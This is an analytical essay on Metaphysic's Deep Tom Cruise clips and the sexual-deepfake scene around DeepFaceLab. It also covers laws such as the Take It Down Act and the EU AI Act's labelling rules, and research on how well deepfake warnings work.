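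The rival project nevertheless refused to help. Its leaders published a statement against non-consensual and deceptive uses, banned people who asked for help with pornography and removed pornographic images from old discussions. Their motives were partly practical, because Google had delisted the project and GitHub, the code-sharing site, had put it behind a login. They also complained that another project had apparently faced no such restrictions, even though it linked directly to a pornography site for technical support. Widder and colleagues don't name this project, but the description fits DeepFaceLab.

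Refusing help did not give the leaders control over how people used the software. Their licence let anyone use the code for any purpose, and they believed they could not revoke that permission. They considered a filter to block pornographic images, but decided that users would remove it or switch to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, but he still used the reports to fix the program. Eleven interviews in one community can't show how most developers behave, but they do show that people who take a refusal seriously can still improve the tool for everyone, including those they have refused.

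Widder and colleagues argue that tools are not neutral, because a tool's design makes some uses easier and others harder. This applies strongly to DeepFaceLab, because its instructions helped make the program usable and a beginner had to visit a pornography site to read them.

Vice's conclusion still goes too far. Downloading a free program pays nobody, and a researcher who cites the paper benefits the site very little. There was also a good reason to prefer DeepFaceLab, since almost all high-quality face swaps were made with it. Refusing to make sexual deepfakes doesn't seem to require giving up code with a bad history.

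The refusal does seem to require withholding things that help abusers, which here were attention and prestige. Umé could have credited DeepFaceLab by name without linking to it. He could also have used his standing among the developers to ask them to move the guide elsewhere. In September 2021 an ordinary member of the server complained that keeping the guide beside a huge collection of sexual deepfakes looked like encouragement. There is no sign that Umé did. Hiding the program's name, however, would have made the company look cleaner and the connection harder for reporters to find, so Graham was right to defend giving credit in itself.

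### Closing the software

Metaphysic's remedy was to write its own software and keep outsiders away from it. The post that set this out reads like an answer to Vice, but it may have come first. It mentions Kendrick Lamar's video for "The Heart Part 5", released on 8 May 2022, and Vice's article includes a screenshot from 16 May, so the post could have appeared shortly before the article or at any time after it. The post's sentence about using "a number of proprietary and open-source software tools" closely matches what the spokesperson told Vice, so the two statements probably date from around the same time.

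The remedy has two advantages. One man Widder and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an app running on a company's server can filter out nude pictures, because every picture passes through that server. An open-source program on a user's own computer can't do this reliably. A company with its own code also no longer tests and publicizes software for a community that makes pornography.

But closing Metaphysic's software did not stop anyone from downloading DeepFaceLab. The company also could not promise complete independence because, as it said in the same post, no company has the resources to maintain its own versions of all the software it uses. It did not say which open-source programs it would keep. Secrecy also makes abuse harder for outsiders to detect. Another interviewee remembered a closed face-swapping app whose maker had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users'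 computers. Outsiders had to trust Metaphysic about what its code did and whom it served.

### The site's closure and the law

Mr. Deepfakes closed in early May 2025. The site said in a notice that it had lost data and that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. Nobody outside the site has established which provider withdrew or why. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the forums had disappeared as well as the videos. Days before the closure, Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Ajder called the closure "a moment to celebrate" in CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*, but he expected the users to regroup somewhere less prominent.

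They may have done so quickly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sites for 48 weeks around these events. They estimated what would have happened otherwise in each sexual-deepfake section using a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornographic sections weighted to match its earlier activity. On one forum, the deepfake section then received about 737 more posts a week than estimated. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site, received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

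The evidence that the closure moved users elsewhere is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The rise on the forum began in March, before either event, and the sections for fakes and celebrities on a third site showed no significant change. Image generators were also improving throughout the period, which could have increased deepfake posts even if no one moved from the closed site. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that the law and the closure together reduced the total.

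Under the American law, which also covers people who post, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to report those that don't. The federal crime concerns publication, so it doesn't cover people who make sexual deepfakes and keep them. The DEFIANCE Act would partly address this by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or requested a sexual deepfake of them without consent. Damages would be at least $150,000 in the version that Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) summarises. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House. Paris Hilton, a former Metaphysic Pro customer, went there to lobby for it in November.

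Metaphysic asked for sexual deepfakes to be treated like revenge pornography, and Britain has gone further. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did the same for making one or asking someone else to make it. The 2023 Act also requires websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom, the regulator, has sent formal information notices to two of the three sites they studied.

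Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is challenging the ban in court. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, writes that people should shun such apps, but that the state's ban is so broad that it is unconstitutional.

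## Disclosure and the charge of normalization

Metaphysic does not seem to have promised in writing to label its videos. Its first post called for content that teaches viewers how the technology works, and Graham presented Deep Tom Cruise as an open and well-meant example. He said in Quartz's *Can deepfakes be ethical* that the intention was never to deceive anyone and that the clips were "clearly labeled" as manipulated.

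### What viewers could see

The most visible label was the account's name, @deeptomcruise. "Deep" was a good hint to people who knew the word "deepfake", but many didn't. Lewis, Vu and colleagues recruited British adults for an experiment with one of Umé's clips, and only about 36 per cent of them had heard of deepfakes (*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 2023).

Some jokes contradicted the label. In the coin trick, the fake Cruise promises that "it's all the real thing", as VICE's *Here’s How Worried You Should Be About Those Tom Cruise Deepfakes* reported. MusicRadar's *Justin Bieber fooled by deepfake Tom Cruise playing guitar* reproduces the caption on a later guitar clip, "Making real music again!" These jokes mislead viewers who don't already know the clips are fake. After the first clips went viral, the real Cruise opened a verified TikTok account with no videos.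 It had 17,700 followers when the fake one had 384,000.

Umé and Fisher posted the first clips anonymously, and Kahn wrote that working out who had made them became a parlour game on social media. By 5 March 2021 Umé had published a "breakdown" video showing how he trained the model and edited the frames. He told Kahn that he never reveals his most technical tricks, such as how he handles the mouth. Withholding them makes sense as a way to hinder imitators, but it makes the video less useful for teaching viewers what to look for, since the mouth had fooled Farid. A breakdown also mostly reaches people who already suspect that a clip is fake.

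Metaphysic itself reported that the label often failed. In June 2021 Graham wrote that the clips had drawn about 150,000 comments. A large number of users were "sending love" to what they believed was the real Cruise, and an equal number were telling them he was synthetic, which Graham found heartening. Comments are a poor measure of what silent viewers thought, and "equal" was probably an impression, not a count. But if he was roughly right, much of the disclosure came from other viewers and reached only people who read the comments.

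Copies of the clips posed a bigger problem for disclosure. In October 2021 Justin Bieber shared footage from the guitar clip on Instagram, tagged Cruise's official account, praised his playing and challenged him to a fight. He seemed to realise his mistake about two hours later, according to Thalen in *Justin Bieber got duped into picking a fight*. MusicRadar pointed out that the name of the account behind the clip might have revealed that it was fake. Bieber's followers had even fewer clues, because his caption named the real Cruise.

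### When a label makes a deepfake honest

Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, set a demanding test for labels. They argue that people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a setting where they think others expect facts. A superhero film is not such a setting, and a video of Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body isn't either, because no reasonable viewer would take it for real. If a deepfake could pass for real, its maker is probably still honest if they label it to prevent deception and believe the label will work. Someone who adds a label only to avoid legal trouble, or who expects many viewers to be fooled anyway, fails the test.

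Umé's purpose was probably honest enough. He told Kahn that he wanted to make people smile and wonder and had "no intention to fool anyone". In February 2021 he may have believed that the account's name was sufficient disclosure. That belief was hard to hold by June, because Graham had just described many commenters who thought the fake was the real man. The company still went on posting under the same name. Flattery and Miller would probably call the later clips bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that their makers wanted an effect and didn't much care whether what they conveyed was true. That judgment is a little harsh, because the two men behind the clips kept explaining in interviews that they were fake.

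Flattery and Miller are even stricter about copies. If a maker publishes to a broad audience and can foresee that somebody will crop out the label, the people who see the cropped version still belong to the intended audience. They contrast this with someone who tells a fishing story to a friend, who then exaggerates it to strangers. The original teller has not been dishonest, because the strangers were never the intended audience.

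This test seems too strict, since almost any satirist whose work might spread would fail it. A fairer test would be whether the maker took easy precautions, such as putting a small mark inside the picture. A determined person can crop the mark out, but it would stay visible in a careless repost like Bieber's, where an account name might be lost.

The same reasoning applies to Metaphysic's film work. *Rogue One* (2016) put the late Peter Cushing's face on another actor without an on-screen notice, and Flattery and Miller think some viewers probably assumed Cushing was alive during filming. By that standard, the makers of *Alien: Romulus* were partly dishonest about Ian Holm unless they told the audience. But Flattery and Miller don't treat every dishonest act as wrong, and a cinema audience loses very little from this mistake.

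Metaphysic's best disclosure came in its 2022 audition on *America's Got Talent*. The singer Daniel Emmet performed on stage while the company's software put the face of Simon Cowell, one of the judges, over Emmet's. Viewers could see both the performer and the fake, so they didn't have to notice a label or know what "deep" meant.

### Whether a label is enough

A label can also fail with viewers who read it and believe it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used DeepFaceLab to make a one-minute video in which a fictional local official appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 Americans watched it after reading a warning that it was a deepfake. Another 100 watched a version of the real recording in which slot-machine noise covered the confession.

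Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The warned group averaged 0.87 and the comparison group −0.40. Of the 75 people who saw the warning, 52 agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to judge him guilty.

A later experiment used a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Among those who saw it without a warning, 88 per cent believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56 per cent of those who were warned. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants were judging invented people, so some may have treated the fake confession as a clue within the story.

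Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same with 1,250 participants in Britain. Their deepfake showed a witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. Warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had only read a summary of the case. Labels may be even less effective for text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95 per cent of participants who saw an authorship label on a policy argument believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the arguments were.

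These results matter more for the political satire that Metaphysic wanted to protect than for a coin trick, which gives viewers nothing important to believe. Even if a fake is well labelled, viewers could think worse of the politician it shows.

### The case for exposure

Graham's broader defence was that people would learn, and he made the historical case for this in Metaphysic's second post of June 2021. In the late nineteenth century, photographers known as pictorialists began to use the camera for art as well as for literal records, and critics worried that this would undermine a shared sense of reality. The worry grew when George Eastman's cheap Kodak camera let anybody take pictures. Graham thought these fears had turned out to be overblown.

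One factor was familiarity, because as more people used the technology, they learned not to take images at face value. They know that magazines retouch their cover models and that Tom Hanks never met President Kennedy, despite their scene in *Forrest Gump*. The other factor was professional norms. Society accepts manipulated pictures in advertising, but the *Los Angeles Times* fired the photographer Brian Walski for altering battlefield images from Iraq without saying so.

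Both examples support a weaker conclusion than Graham wanted. People doubt magazine covers because they know magazines alter them, but they don't have the same reason to doubt a casual phone video of a man playing golf. Walski lost his job because he broke his employer's rule, but nobody can fire an anonymous TikTok user. His case is an argument for strict disclosure, since his offence was hiding the change. Photographers also had more than a century between the first Kodak and Walski to work out their norms, while deepfake makers were moving much faster. Farid told Kahn in 2022 that he had recently expected convincing live deepfakes to take five years, but they had taken about two.

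Umé and Graham made a simpler version of the argument about their own work. CinemaBlend's *After Tom Cruise Deepfake Went Viral, Creator Speaks Out About Fooling People* reported that Umé said he wanted people to see how good deepfakes could be so that they would not fall for one later. Graham told Kahn that the company entered *America's Got Talent* partly to raise awareness and to push people to give up the idea that "seeing is believing". In Marr (2022), *Can A Metaverse AI Win America's Got Talent*, Graham also advised people to pause before sharing a video or becoming outraged by it.

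Raising awareness of deepfakes was clearly not Metaphysic's only reason for auditioning. In its post about the audition, the company said that its aim had always been to delight the audience, and that it looked forward to raising "more awareness of our platform". Umé told *The Washington Post* that the show was a chance "to raise awareness and show off what we can do", and Small repeated the remark in *Simon Cowell Declares Controversial Deepfake Act the 'Best of the Season'*. An advertisement can still teach people something, and Metaphysic said the show drew an average of 10 million viewers. But a company advertising deepfakes has good reason to make them look wonderful and little reason to dwell on fraud.

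### The charge of normalization

Critics feared that Metaphysic's publicity would do harm by normalizing deepfakes, making them seem ordinary and acceptable through repeated, respectable use. They argued that use by a prime-time show, film studios and football associations would make deepfakes respectable and attract money, customers and engineers. The tools would then become better and cheaper, and people who wanted to commit fraud or make sexual deepfakes would get them before anyone had built safeguards.

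Named critics who make the whole argument are hard to find. Small cites unnamed critics who thought it dangerous to popularize deepfakes because bad actors could use them to spread lies. Vice's Motherboard reporters made a related claim about crediting DeepFaceLab. An ordinary Twitter user put the complaint most directly in March 2021, asking why people saw deepfakes as a quirky, funny tool and not as a weapon. Cohen quoted the tweet in *Deepfake Tom Cruise fooled the internet* and also found advertisements for a face-swapping app on TikTok.

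Experts in the same coverage made narrower points. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, said the Cruise clips showed a need for "synthetic media detection + labels ASAP". Those safeguards would not require Umé to stop. Farid called live deepfakes "phishing scams on steroids" and worried that industry standards might come too late and be too weak to prevent widespread abuse. He did not tell Kahn that Metaphysic should stay off television, and he joined the company's advisory board seven months later.

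Scholars also seem to have written little about the argument. Philosophers have written more about whether the spread of deepfakes will make people sceptical of all recordings. Flattery and Miller discuss several who think it might, in which case deepfakes would no longer fool most people. Flattery and Miller themselves doubt that most people will become so sceptical any time soon, if ever.

The argument is weakest where it goes from saying that Metaphysic made deepfakes respectable to saying that it helped them spread. Sexual deepfakes were common and DeepFaceLab was free before Metaphysic existed, so criminals could easily have learned about the technology without seeing it on a talent show. Graham told CNN, in a remark that My Kiss Radio repeated, that the technology was moving forward "whether anybody likes it, really".

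That reply is too convenient, because Graham also boasted to Kahn of a twentyfold improvement in the quality of his company's deepfakes within a year. A company can't take credit for advancing a technology while denying that it affects the pace. In its post about the audition, Metaphysic said it wanted to let "anyone" make hyperreal media "at internet scale", which is close to what the critics feared. Its plan to keep its software closed and moderated would have reduced the danger, if it could moderate that many users.

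Martin Anderson, the former Metaphysic employee, observed in 2026 that publicised film deepfakes had declined. If respectable use simply led to more respectable use, one would expect them to have increased. Film-makers may have lost interest or moved to other kinds of AI video. They may also use face replacement as much as before but no longer think it worth announcing, which would be a form of normalization. Metaphysic's technology won an engineering Emmy that September, which suggests that the industry still respects the method, but the award was for past work and isn't evidence of how often film-makers use the method now.

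### Sam Gregory's complaint

Sam Gregory, then program director of the human rights organisation Witness, had a different objection. He told VICE in March 2021 that coverage of the Cruise clips exaggerated how easy such deepfakes were to make. Umé was among the best in the world and had a skilled impersonator to work with. Gregory said most misleading videos were "shallowfakes", real footage crudely edited or put in a false context.

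He was right about 2021, but this part of his complaint was soon out of date. In September 2022, Kahn reported that free software let people with almost no technical skill make a passable live deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky made their vegan influencer, which they tested in September 2024, from a single three-minute video of an actor. Umé's deepfake took thousands of images and was probably more polished, but theirs convinced most people who saw it without a warning.

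Gregory also said that talk of "seeing is no longer believing" helps authoritarians and conspiracy theorists dismiss real footage, and this point has held up better than his other one. VICE gave the example of a woman in Myanmar whose workout video accidentally captured a military coup. Many amateur investigators wrongly called the video a deepfake. The slogan that worried Gregory is almost exactly the lesson Graham later hoped to teach on *America's Got Talent*.

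### What general warnings do to judgement

Lewis and colleagues came closest to testing that lesson on Metaphysic's own material. Their 1,093 participants first watched a minute of a genuine Cruise interview. One group then saw five genuine clips, and another saw four genuine clips and one of Umé's deepfakes. Neither group got a warning, and 34.1 per cent of the first group and 32.9 per cent of the second noticed something out of the ordinary.

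A third group saw the same clips as the second, but learned beforehand that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out the fake and nothing else. Forty-five per cent flagged more than one video, and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine clip. The phrase "at least one" may have encouraged this. Of those who chose a single video, 39 per cent were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

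The figures for prior knowledge are worse for Graham's case, because knowing about deepfakes seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better judges. In the two groups without a warning, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were not significantly better at noticing when a fake was there.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested a general warning in their second experiment, with 275 participants. Some were warned only that deepfake videos exist. The average guilt rating among those who then saw the fake confession was 0.73, compared with 2.14 without a warning. For the real confession, it was 1.49, compared with 2.18. The general warning did not make either group significantly more likely to think that the video was fake.

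The larger fall for the fake is weak evidence of better judgement, because each group had only about 40 people and the experiment did not show that the warning worked differently on fake and real video. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. Spearing and colleagues reviewed earlier research and also conclude that such warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often lower trust in everything.

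These experiments do not show that Metaphysic's television act did harm. They did not test demonstrations like a singer turning into Simon Cowell, which probably teach viewers more than reading one sentence does. They also did not test whether entertainment makes deepfakes seem acceptable, so they do not support the normalization argument. They do suggest that knowing about deepfakes is not enough to protect people. Labelling a particular fake seems safer than teaching people to doubt videos in general, provided the label is accurate. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely labelling the real confession as a deepfake cut the share of people who believed it because of the video from 90 to 66 per cent. The drop was smaller in the third experiment.

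### Labelling under European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. Article 50 also requires people or companies that use AI to make a deepfake to tell viewers clearly that it is artificial, no later than when they first see it.

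The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the one Graham used for "malicious deepfakes". It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text* noted that under the draft guidelines, the maker's good intentions are no defence. The rule is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, whose makers can disclose the fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

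If Metaphysic launched @deeptomcruise in Europe today, it could probably claim the lighter rule for parody, but it would still have to disclose that the clips were deepfakes. A breakdown video published after the clips would come too late, and it is doubtful whether the account's name alone would be clear enough. An amateur posting the same clips might have no duty to disclose, because the EU's AI Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

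Much therefore depends on the platforms. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500 of them. The deepfakes they identified had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of them.

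The researchers also uploaded AI-generated content with standard provenance signals of the kind Brahma says it embeds in its files. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of these uploads and commonly stripped out the signals afterwards, so a file that someone downloads and reposts may carry no record of its origin.
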